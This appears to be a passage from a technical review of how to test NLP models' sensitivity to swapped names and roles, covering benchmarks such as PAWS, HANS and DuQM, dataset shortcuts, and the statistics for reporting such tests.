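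Yan and colleagues found no sign that a first name's popularity in the United States affects a model's score, though the name's origin can. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6 with American names and 44.8 with Chinese names, while the gap for SpanBERT was only 3.9 points. The larger version of BERT started about three points higher but lost about as much as the smaller one, so model size made little difference to the gap.

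A small average loss can also hide larger changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) put African names into a version of SQuAD in which about half of the questions have no answer in the passage. The exact-match score of a large BERT model fell by only 1.5 points overall, but it fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on questions with an answer and rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on questions without one. The unfamiliar names made the model more likely to respond that there was no answer.

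Results for current models vary just as widely. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, asked models about veiled insults in scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. Consistent renaming of the characters lowered Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy on 508 questions from 67.9% to 58.2%, averaged over two renamings. A much smaller model's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 32.5%, but after training on expert readings of scenes from the same drama, it scored 63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with the new ones. *STAGE* (2026) covers 5,010 questions about 151 screenplays. Replacing the characters' names with pseudonyms slightly lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, but the confidence interval for each change included zero.

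### Word replacements in natural language inference

Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) report a closely related measurement for NLI in *MERGE*. They replaced ordinary words instead of names, choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. In one example, a "yellow dog" running in a field near a mountain becomes a "teenage dog", and the hypothesis that a teenage dog is running outdoors still follows.

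Language models that fill in missing words suggested the replacements. Zgreabăn and colleagues kept a suggestion only if it was the same part of speech as the original, did not already occur in the pair, and was at least as probable in both sentences as the word it replaced. They used only pairs with at least 20 acceptable variants, which left 2,222 from SNLI and about 7,700 from MultiNLI. In a final manual check of 100 variants per dataset, they rated 91% of the SNLI variants and at least 98% of the MultiNLI ones as good. The rest were odd or clumsy, but the correct answer had not changed in any of them.

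The models included BERT, RoBERTa and other models fine-tuned on NLI data. They also included two general-purpose language models from 2024, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B, which were prompted with six solved examples. For the models the paper reports on in detail, accuracy on individual variants was close to accuracy on the original pairs, so the average replacement again did little harm.

Zgreabăn and colleagues then used a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if the model is right on at least a given share of its variants. Most models matched their original accuracy only when the required share was about half or less. When it was 60% or more, the stricter score was significantly lower than the original accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models generalise poorly.

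A model can get a figure of about half even when its answers are consistent for most pairs. Suppose it classifies 90 of 100 original pairs correctly. On the variants, it is right every time for 88 pairs, wrong every time for eight, and right half the time for the other four, so its average accuracy is also 90%. If a pair needs at least half of its variants right to pass, 92 pairs pass. If it needs more than half, 88 pass. The model therefore matches its original accuracy only up to a threshold of 50%, although its answers are consistent for 96 of the 100 pairs.

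This pattern extends beyond the example because the stricter score, averaged over all thresholds, always equals the average accuracy on variants. If that average is close to the original accuracy, the score has to start at or above the original accuracy and end at or below it, and will often cross it in between. The size of the drop at the strictest thresholds is a better measure of inconsistency than the crossing point.

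They also found that when a model had classified the original pair correctly, it classified 97% of the variants correctly, and that it did clearly worse on variants of pairs it had got wrong. If the 3% of errors were independent, only 54% of the correctly classified pairs would have no errors after 20 tries. That share would be higher if the errors were concentrated in a few difficult pairs.

These results only partly carry over to names. Zgreabăn and colleagues left out words that the language models split into pieces. This would exclude many unfamiliar names, which did the most damage in question answering. Their replacements also had to fit the context at least as well as the original word, whereas a company drawn at random from a list may not fit at all. Both restrictions make their test easier than a name swap. But replacing an ordinary word can change the scene described, as the teenage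 dog example shows, and this could make their test harder. The test supports the view that NLI models can be less consistent than their average accuracy suggests, but it does not measure how much names in particular affect them.

A side experiment with SNLI used replacement words whose letters had been scrambled. Accuracy with these words was the lowest at lenient thresholds but the highest at the strictest ones. One possible reason is that meaningless strings carry little information that a model can use, so its answers vary less from one string to the next. If invented names have the same effect, a model could look more stable with them than with real names while understanding the sentences less well.

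### What a report of a swap test should contain

A report should give the mean score over random names, the worst-case score, the number of tries used to find the worst case, paired confidence intervals and the result of a control edit.

The mean across swaps estimates what happens when a new name appears in ordinary use. It should be reported with the share of individual swaps that changed the answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the mean. The worst case matters more if someone can choose the name to get a particular answer, or if any inconsistency is unacceptable. The worst case is hard to interpret without the number of tries and the list of names. Reporting stability after 1, 5, 10 and 50 names would also show whether stability levels off or keeps falling.

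It also helps to report how often the model gives each answer before and after the edit. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested current models on MultiNLI pairs after removing all the nouns, a much more drastic edit than a name swap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave one answer to 87% of the pairs, up from 52% before the edit. Based on raw accuracy, it appeared to keep only 22% of its advantage over guessing, but the figure was 49% after correcting for its preference for that answer.

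Confidence intervals for the change in accuracy should be calculated from paired answers, because the same items appear before and after the swap. Suppose that after one swap in each of 218 pairs, 12 right answers become wrong and eight wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls by 4 in 218, or 1.8 points, although 9% of the answers have changed. A paired calculation uses only the 20 changed answers and gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.8 points to a gain of 2.2, so this result would not be enough to establish that the swap lowers accuracy. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give a standard error of about 3.8 points at an accuracy of around 80%, and nearly double the width of the interval.

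*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using such item-by-item differences, with standard errors that account for groups of related items. The 50 versions of one pair are a group like this, and counting them as 50 separate items would make the result look far more certain than it is. Prompted models add more noise because they may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions in which averaging repeated answers lowers the paired standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

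A control edit changes the wording but keeps the names and the meaning, such as replacing "sits on" with "serves on" in both of the Magner sentences. The tester applies as many control edits to the same pairs as there were names. If 50 of these rewordings also make 13% of the pairs unstable, the name swaps are no evidence of a sensitivity specific to names. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports a similar case for swaps that change a person's gender in a prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the answers almost as often, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of gender was general sensitivity to wording.

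Another useful control is to test models on items they cannot have seen. *ALIAS* (2026) tests whether models write correct TLA+ specifications, formal descriptions of how software should behave. Renaming lowered a Qwen model's correctness by 4.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 8.4), even on tasks it had never seen. Memory of those tasks could not have caused that loss, so a drop after renaming does not prove memorisation.

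If names have a larger effect than the control edit, any of several properties of a name could be the cause. *CineSubBench* (2026) found that new character names lowered the average quality of what five models wrote about films from their subtitles, though the interval excluded zero for only two of them. Changing a name can alter its gender, cultural associations, frequency, how the model splits it into tokens and how familiar the model is with the character, all at once. To separate these effects, a tester has to choose replacements that differ in one property and match in the others.

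## Testing whether a model notices that a name or role has changed

A model that ignored names would pass every test that changes a name in both texts, but it would also accept that "Anna sold the house" means the same as "Clara sold the house". High stability under such replacements is therefore a good sign only if the model's prediction also changes when the correct answer does. Directional tests check this by changing the name in only one text or by exchanging two people's roles.

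### Name tests on Quora questions

Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on QQP, where each was about 91% accurate, and then ran both kinds of test on them. The table shows the share of tests each model failed, including results for some edits unrelated to names.

| Edit | Correct result | BERT failed | RoBERTa failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name changed in both questions | no change | 11.8% | 9.4% |
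| Name changed in one question | "different" | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| First word and names kept, the rest rewritten | "different" | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Word replaced with a synonym | no change | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Two neighbouring letters transposed | no change | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Order of the two questions reversed | no change | 4.4% | 2.2% |

In the invariance tests, where the answer should not change, a model fails only if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, which excludes tiny shifts across the threshold. Where the answer should be "different", the model fails if it answers "duplicate", so it passes on any pair it had already labeled "different". Because the 0.1 margin applies only to the invariance tests, a little of the gap between 11.8% and 35.1% may come from how failures are counted.

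Changing a name in both questions hurt performance no more than replacing a word with a synonym, so these results are not evidence that the models are especially sensitive to names. Failing to notice a changed name was the more common problem. Even so, a model that ignored names completely would have failed nearly every test that changed the name in only one question of a pair it had called duplicates.

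Word overlap is a likely reason for the misses. After "Donald Trump" becomes "John Green" in one of two questions about what India thinks of him, most of the other words still match. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the failures to "anchoring on named entities too strongly", which fits the tests that keep the names and rewrite the rest. That explanation fits the one-sided swaps less well, because the models answered "duplicate" even though the names differed. A tendency to count shared words, names or not, would explain both results. The rewriting test is also less reliable, because a language model filled in the new words and may sometimes have produced a real paraphrase.

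The role tests use short invented questions, and their results are harder to explain. RoBERTa labeled "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates, and failed every test of this kind. It also failed every test on symmetric relations, such as being related to someone, where swapping the names doesn't change the meaning. If the model treated all questions with the same words as duplicates, it would make the first error but not the second.

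BERT failed 65.8% of the tests in which a passive question keeps the meaning ("Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?") and 97.4% of the tests in which the passive reverses it ("Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?"). A model that compared the names in order and ignored the grammar would make both errors. But these tests repeat a few sentence patterns with different names, so a model tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. The failure rates are therefore not estimates of how often BERT would confuse roles in ordinary questions.

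### Changed names and swapped roles in inference

*Understanding Roles and Entities* (Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral, 2019) introduces an NLI dataset for each kind of edit. NER-CHANGED (NER stands for named entity recognition) tests whether a model notices a changed name. Many of its sentences come from bAbI, a collection of very simple artificial stories. The researchers turned bAbI sentences with one name into 398 templates, such as "personX moved to the hallway", and filled them with 15 gender-neutral names. They did the same with sentences containing two names. Another 945 templates came from longer, more natural sentences that mention a person, city or country. If the premise and hypothesis have different names, the label is neutral.

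ROLE-SWAPPED pairs a sentence such as "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" with "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle", again with the label neutral. The researchers used VerbNet, a dictionary that lists the roles each verb takes, to select 646 verbs with two roles that the same kind of entity can fill. They took sentences from VerbNet and from a corpus annotated with questions about roles. The automatic label would be wrong for a symmetric verb such as "meet".

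Both datasets also contain entailment pairs, in which the hypothesis is identical to the premise. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and two older neural models, DecAtt and ESIM, before and after training on such pairs.

| Test set | Training data | DecAtt | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NER-CHANGED | SNLI only | 59.3% | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| NER-CHANGED | SNLI and NER-CHANGED | 88.4% | 52.0% | 80.6% |
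| ROLE-SWAPPED | SNLI only | 54.6% | 54.0% | 20.8% |
| ROLE-SWAPPED | SNLI and ROLE-SWAPPED | 75.1% | 87.3% | 72.2% |

A model that always answered "entailment" would be right only on the identical pairs, so it would match BERT's score of 8.4% if about one pair in twelve were identical. After the extra training, BERT did far better on both sets and still classified about 89% of SNLI pairs correctly. The name test used templates and names that were absent from training, so BERT had not simply memorised them.

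However, every entailment pair in both datasets consists of two identical sentences. A model trained on them could learn to answer "neutral" whenever two sentences differ slightly, without learning anything about names or roles. To rule out this shortcut, the datasets would need pairs that differ slightly but have the same meaning, such as an active sentence and its passive version.

ESIM scores low on names because, like DecAtt, it compares the two sentences word by word, using numerical representations in which "John" and "Peter" are very similar. Mitra and colleagues point out that a pair with different names therefore looks much like a pair of identical sentences. They added a signal for whether two words are exactly the same string, and ESIM's accuracy after training on NER-CHANGED rose from 52.0% to 92.6%. For swapped roles, where both sentences contain the same names, the signal raised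 accuracy only from 87.3% to 90.3%.

### Whether different names make a pair neutral or contradictory

The right label for a changed name depends on whether both sentences describe the same event, as with the boats sinking in two different oceans. Mitra and colleagues label "Kendall moved to the hallway" and "Peyton moved to the hallway" neutral, which allows for the sentences to describe two different events.

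Bowman and colleagues explain why annotators can't follow a general rule of always or never assuming that two sentences describe the same event. If they never assume it, they will find contradictions only between very general statements. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since a single event cannot be both. Entities raise the same problem, because "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" means New York.

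BERT's 8.4% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. BERT had learned from SNLI, where the shared photo makes "contradiction" a defensible answer to a pair like Kendall and Peyton's. Mitra and colleagues count both "contradiction" and "entailment" as wrong, but only "entailment" would suggest that BERT had missed the new name. The accuracy figure doesn't show which wrong answer BERT gave, although they do report that ESIM answered "entailment" with 82% confidence for a changed name and 96% for a swapped role. Some of BERT's improvement may also come from learning which label the new dataset uses for such pairs.

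Williams and colleagues expected the problem to be serious in MultiNLI, because government documents are more abstract than photo captions, but found that it was not a major issue. However, people wrote those hypotheses with a particular label in mind. Swapping names automatically does not involve that judgment, so good agreement on MultiNLI does not guarantee good agreement on swapped pairs.

For some relations, changing a name creates a contradiction without any assumption about events. A person has only one birthplace, so "Anna was born in Paris" contradicts "Anna was born in Athens". Mitra and colleagues label some changed numbers as contradictions for a similar reason, since a plant that produces 4 megawatts does not produce 5.

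### Same words, different meaning

PAWS is a paraphrase dataset, so it avoids the question of events. It also avoids the shortcut in Mitra and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from QQP and Wikipedia and used a program to tag each word's part of speech and each name's type. The program then rearranged the words and names within each sentence, filling each position with one of the same kind, and used a language model to keep the result natural. In one pair, the first sentence has Jerry looking over Tom's shoulder and getting punched, and the second swaps the two names. Other pairs swap adjectives or dates, so PAWS tests word order in general as well as roles.

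Five people judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four agreed in their experiments. Human judgement was necessary because 33% of the rearranged Quora questions and 12% of the rearranged Wikipedia sentences kept their original meaning, so automatically labelling every rearrangement "different" would have been wrong that often. To get more paraphrases of the Wikipedia sentences, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back.

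BERT trained on QQP was right on 90.5% of ordinary QQP pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, with no loss on QQP. The same addition raised the accuracy of a much simpler model, which uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT could therefore use word order, but the QQP training data rarely required it.

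The improvement carried over only partly to sentences from a different source. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DIIN, another neural model, and measured how well its scores separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases among the Wikipedia pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100. DIIN scored 46.0 after training on QQP alone, 70.5 after adding PAWS pairs from Quora, and 92.9 after adding PAWS pairs from Wikipedia instead.

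Two sentences can mislead a model even when many of their words differ. Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, changed ordinary words in two ways. In paraphrase pairs, they replaced words that occur in both sentences, turning two questions about the "purpose of life" into two about the "measure of value". In unrelated pairs, they put the same words into both sentences, such as "credit score" into a question about recovering a Gmail account and one about school management software. Neither change should alter the correct answer.

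BERT's accuracy on QQP pairs fell from 94.3% to 24.1%. On the unrelated questions alone, it fell from 99.6% to 14.8%, so a few shared words were often enough for BERT to call them duplicates. These are worst-case results, because the program searched for the replacements most likely to fool the model. Some of the labels were also wrong. People who judged a sample of the QQP pairs that had fooled BERT agreed with the intended label for 79% of them. If the rest were not real errors, BERT's failure rate was about 60%, not 76%. Training on modified pairs raised its accuracy to 66.0%.

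### Names and roles in Chinese questions

*DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates names from roles more clearly. The researchers edited queries from a Chinese search engine and kept an edited query only if a real user had also typed it. Three annotators labelled each of the 10,121 resulting pairs. The researchers fine-tuned six models on LCQMC, a large Chinese question-matching dataset. All six were right on 87% to 88% of LCQMC's test pairs, but on only 67% to 74% of DuQM's.

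The models were good at detecting changed names. Depending on the model, they correctly answered "different" for 94.5% to 96.0% of pairs with a changed place, 91.2% to 94.9% with a changed organisation and 88.7% to 93.2% with a changed person. For changed product names, such as "iphone 6" and "iphone6x", the range was 82.4% to 88.8%. They did nearly as well on changed ordinary nouns, at 86.6% to 89.4%.

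Exchanging two items within a question was much harder. On pairs such as "flights from Beijing to Shanghai" and "flights from Shanghai to Beijing", accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 52.0%. When the exchange did not affect the meaning, as in "eating fish with egg" and "eating egg with fish", accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 98.0%. A model that ignored word order entirely would score 0% on the first kind of pair and 100% on the second. The smaller BERT model came close, with 14.5% and 97.3%. A large version of RoBERTa reached 52.0% and 93.3%, so it made more use of word order but was slightly less accurate where order does not matter.

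These models missed a changed name much less often than the English models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested. The languages and training data differ, so the cause is unclear. The search queries are very short, so a changed name may be easier to notice because it makes up a large part of the text. But even in these short queries, the models often missed an inserted word. For example, they correctly distinguished at most 26.9% of pairs that differed by an added adjective, such as "types of apps" and "types of mobile apps".

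### Language models and embedding models since 2023

Newer models can follow a description of the task, so a tester can tell them how names should affect the answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, tried this with the QQP tests of Ribeiro and colleagues and similar tests for other tasks. The instructions lowered average performance for models with fewer than a billion parameters and raised it for models with three billion or more. These averages cover many kinds of test, so they do not show how well the models handled names.

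Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared models' internal representations of sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with those of the passive and role-swapped versions. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the representations were more alike when two sentences had the same grammatical structure, whether or not the roles were the same. People's similarity ratings, by contrast, reflected the roles. Some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reliably distinguished who acted on whom, so the information was available in the models but had little effect on their overall representation of the sentence.

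*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gave language models two facts, such as what Ruby eats and what Simon eats, and asked about one of the people. The models correctly answered every question in the calibration set, with both active and passive sentences. The internal change associated with switching the question from one person to the other stayed much the same when the names changed, but reversed when the order of the facts was reversed. The models apparently track people by the order in which they are mentioned. This method would work equally well with any names, though two short facts are an easy test.

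Role swaps still mislead embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 of these models with an original sentence, a paraphrase and an altered version with a different meaning. A model fails if it rates the altered version as close to the original as the paraphrase is, or closer. Models failed on 20.8% of role swaps, 29.2% of added negations and 31.0% of antonyms. Guessing would give a failure rate of 50%, according to *ALEE* (2026), which extends the test to other languages. *Sentence Smith* kept an altered sentence only if an NLI model was over 90% confident that it contradicted the original. This probably removed some of the hardest role swaps, so the true failure rate on them may be higher.

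Embedding models can also give names too much weight in a long text. *What is in a name?* (2025) compares a short story with two variants, one with the same plot but different names and one with the same name but the opposite meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small gave the renamed version a similarity to the original of 0.755 and the version with the opposite meaning 0.826. This is only one example, and other tests find that such models overlook changed roles.

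A knowledge graph can make roles explicit because it stores each claim as a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Context?*, use a language model to extract such graphs from two texts, then combine the graphs' similarity with an embedding-based score. In one of their examples from PAWS, Renzo Furlan beats Thomas Johansson in one sentence and loses to him in the other. The embedding model sentence-T5 gave the pair a similarity of 0.99, while the graph method gave it 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5 for "same".

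On a larger sample, the graph method's advantage is modest. It had an F1 of 0.766 on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, compared with 0.674 for sentence-T5. Half of the pairs were paraphrases, so always answering "same" would give an F1 of 0.667. But for each dataset, the researchers chose the best of 11 ways to combine the two scores, which favours their method. ROUGE-L, an old measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, ranked paraphrases above other pairs slightly better than the graph method did.

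Arumugam and colleagues also used 399 pairs of Wikipedia passages in which a program had replaced or deleted entities and relations. The graph method had an F1 of 0.872 on these pairs, higher than every embedding model they tried, but ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words, scored a perfect 1.000. The researchers set this result aside as an artifact of the dataset, but it means that counting words is enough to solve the test, so a high score isn't evidence that a method can tell who did what.

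These recent results do not show how often a current large language model fails on one-sided name swaps. The figures for BERT and RoBERTa are several years old and should not be applied to current models without a new test.

### Separating oversensitive from insensitive models

A new test should apply both kinds of swap to the same pairs. Suppose a model correctly answers "same" for 100 pairs, including "Anna sold the house to Benjamin" and "Benjamin bought the house from Anna". The tester replaces "Anna" with "Clara" in both sentences, then in only one of them, and does the same with a new name for every other pair. The results might look like this:

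| | Name changed in one text: model answers "different" (right) | Name changed in one text: model answers "same" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Name changed in both texts: model answers "same" (right) | 57 pairs: follows the names | 31 pairs: insensitive |
| Name changed in both texts: model answers "different" (wrong) | 8 pairs: oversensitive | 4 pairs: inconsistent |

This model fails 12 of the two-sided tests and 35 of the one-sided ones, close to BERT's failure rates on QQP. Most of its errors come from missing changed names. A model with 8 insensitive and 31 oversensitive pairs would make the same total number of errors, but mostly because it treats a new name as a sign of a different meaning even when the names match. The four inconsistent pairs, which the model labels "different" when the names match and "same" when they do not, may reflect an association with a particular name or a score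 close to the threshold.

The tester needs to count each combination of results directly, because the two failure rates do not determine them. If 12 of 100 pairs fail one test and 35 fail the other, between 53 and 65 pairs could pass both. The same table works for roles, with an active-to-passive rewording in place of the two-sided name change and a role swap in place of the one-sided change.

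## Checking for shortcuts in benchmark data and in the names themselves

Name swaps can show that a model's answers depend on something they should not, but not where that dependence comes from. It may come from the labelled pairs used to train the model or from what the model learned about names during pretraining. Testers can check the data itself for several such shortcuts, often before running any swaps.

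### Classifiers that see only one text

The easiest check is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Because the classifier has no premise to infer from, any accuracy above that of always choosing the most common label must come from the wording of the hypotheses or from background knowledge.

Two teams tried this in 2018. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. The accuracies were close:

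| Dataset | Commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The clues come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption about some activity, many SNLI workers wrote that the person was asleep or that nobody was there. "Sleeping" appeared in 108 of the hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues examined, and 88% of those were contradictions, as were all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody". Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", while neutral ones tend to be longer and add details such as "tall", "sad" or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to the instructions. SNLI workers saw sample pairs about two dogs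 in a field, which already had "animals outdoors" in the entailment and a purpose in the neutral hypothesis.

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and it did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label. But the classifier also scored 86.6% on a dataset of automatically generated hypotheses about the roles that things play in events, against 65.4% for the most common label. Some of that success reflects knowledge of word meanings. Without a premise, a reader can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. A high hypothesis-only score therefore doesn't always mean that the annotation was careless. The counterpart in prompted models is attestation bias, where a model may judge a hypothesis from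 memory.

In another of the ten datasets, a hypothesis's grammar can reveal its label. The hypotheses were made by replacing words automatically, and those with bad replacements were labelled "not entailed", as when "the way the system works" became "the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed". A one-sided name swap can create the same problem if the edited sentences are clumsier than the untouched ones and always carry the label "different". Running a one-text classifier on the finished test set would reveal this.

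The tester can also measure how much names contribute by training one hypothesis-only classifier on the original text and another on the same text with every name replaced by a placeholder. If the first is clearly more accurate, the names in that dataset carry information about the labels. SNLI has so few names that its clues to the labels must be almost entirely in ordinary words.

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to divide the test pairs into easy ones, which it labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it did not. DIIN, one of the best NLI models of the time, was right on 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. But hard pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons, and a model that simply followed the clues would score far below 72.7% on them, because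 those clues point to the wrong label.

Deleting the easy pairs does not reliably remove shortcuts from a dataset. If every contradiction containing the word "no" is deleted, the word is left in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

### NLI data written by language models

Language models now write much of the data that people once wrote, and their text can have even more regular patterns. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral almost the same instructions as SNLI's workers, along with a third of SNLI's training captions. They trained a BERT classifier on the hypotheses alone. It classified 86% to 96% of the model-written hypotheses correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 72% of SNLI's.

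This came from GPT-4 reusing the same contradictions, not from wrong labels. The two researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training hypotheses, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions. If few hypotheses contain the word twice, it appears in about a third of all GPT-4's contradictions. A classifier that looked for only ten words was more than 60% accurate on each of the model-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

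The three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the output, though many dataset builders would. Newer models may vary their hypotheses more. Still, a model-written pair can have the right label and wording that reveals it, so such data needs to be checked for both label errors and revealing wording.

### Word overlap

Some shortcuts need both texts, and a hypothesis-only classifier cannot find them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS for one such shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The shortcut is to answer "entailment" when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. HANS covers three versions of it, which these pairs illustrate:

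- **The same words in any order.** "Anna paid Benjamin" does not entail "Benjamin paid Anna".
- **An unbroken run of words.** "The man who phoned Anna left" does not entail "Anna left".
- **A complete clause.** "If Anna left, Benjamin stayed" does not entail "Anna left".

McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MultiNLI usually misclassified such pairs. As *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) summarizes it, high overlap leads models to predict entailment whatever the actual relationship.

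A model trained on SNLI could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, the rule would be right for about 96% of the pairs it covers. It covers only about 3% of SNLI pairs, so it cannot add much to a model's score. A looser rule, that more word overlap makes entailment more likely, would apply to nearly every pair. It could also explain why models miss changed names and swapped roles.

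### How often a question appears in QQP

Labels in semantic matching data can be predicted without reading the text. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019; not the team that created PAWS) predicted QQP's labels from three numbers: how often the first question appears in the dataset, how often the second appears, and how many other questions are paired with both. On a test set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates, these predictions were right for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 82.6% for a neural network that read the questions.

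A pair in Quora's dataset is probably a duplicate if both questions appear often, and probably not if one appears often and the other rarely. The likely cause is how Quora built the dataset. The first sample had too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, partly from lists of related questions. Many of the added questions may appear only once or twice.

A model's input includes the questions but not these counts, though the model can learn to recognise questions that recur in its training data. The researchers trained a neural network on QQP and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself. Every pair was an exact duplicate, yet the network tended to give lower scores to questions that had appeared only once.

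This complicates name swaps on QQP. Replacing the name in a frequent question produces a question the model has probably never seen. If the model then answers "different", it may be reacting to the new question as a whole rather than to the name. Rewording the question while keeping the name also produces an unseen question, so this control edit would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also propose a way to score models on the existing data. They estimate each pair's probability of being a duplicate from the three numbers alone, then give more weight to pairs whose true label was less likely under that estimate. On balanced data, if the estimated probability of "duplicate" is 80%, the pair gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, if it is a duplicate and 1/0.2, or 5, if it is not. Models then gain nothing by following the sampling pattern, provided that the estimates are accurate.

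MRPC hardly has this problem. Predicting its labels from the same three numbers gave 66.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for always choosing the most common label. This kind of sampling bias is therefore unlikely to explain the Magner result, which is based on MRPC pairs.

### Testing whether a name predicts a label

A name can become a clue if it happens to occur mostly under one label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for this that works for any word. The test is based on the assumption that no single word in a language understanding task should carry information about the label by itself. This is debatable for a word like "amazing" in film reviews, because it does tend to accompany praise. It is easier to accept for names in paired texts, because replacing a name with another of the same type in both texts usually leaves the correct label unchanged.

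The test compares the share of a name's pairs that have a given label with the share expected if the name made no difference:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of pairs with the name, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the expected share. Suppose a name occurs in 40 pairs, of which 30 are positive, in a dataset where half of all pairs are positive. Then p̂ is 0.75, the denominator is √(0.25/40), or about 0.079, and z is 0.25/0.079, or about 3.2. If the name had no connection with the label, the chance of 30 or more positive pairs out of 40 would be about 0.1%.

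The expected share has to match how often the label occurs in the dataset. Gardner and colleagues use one third for SNLI, which has three labels of roughly equal size. In MRPC, 67% of pairs are positive, so the same 30 out of 40 would give a z of only about 1.1, which is not statistically significant.

The value of z also depends on how the tester counts occurrences. Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately. In semantic matching, a name usually appears in both texts, so the example would have 80 occurrences instead of 40, and z would rise to about 4.5 with no new evidence. Counting each pair once is better. Even then, pairs may not be independent, because several can come from one news story or involve the same popular question. In that case z overstates the evidence, and the tester should count stories or groups of questions instead.

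A tester who checks many names needs a stricter threshold. Suppose 500 company names each occur in 40 pairs and none has any connection with the label. The chance that at least one of them has 30 or more positive pairs is about 43%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 0.01, so each word needed a p-value below about 0.00000036, which corresponds to a z of nearly 5. For 500 names, the threshold is a z of about 4.1. The example name falls well short of this and would need about 34 positive pairs out of 40 to pass.

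The correction makes false alarms rare, but it also makes real associations with uncommon names harder to detect. If a name occurs in 30 MRPC training pairs, about as many as "Microsoft", we would expect about ten of those pairs to be non-paraphrases. With 500 names to check, the test would flag the name only if at least about 22 were non-paraphrases. A tester interested in one particular name can avoid the correction by choosing it before looking at the labels.

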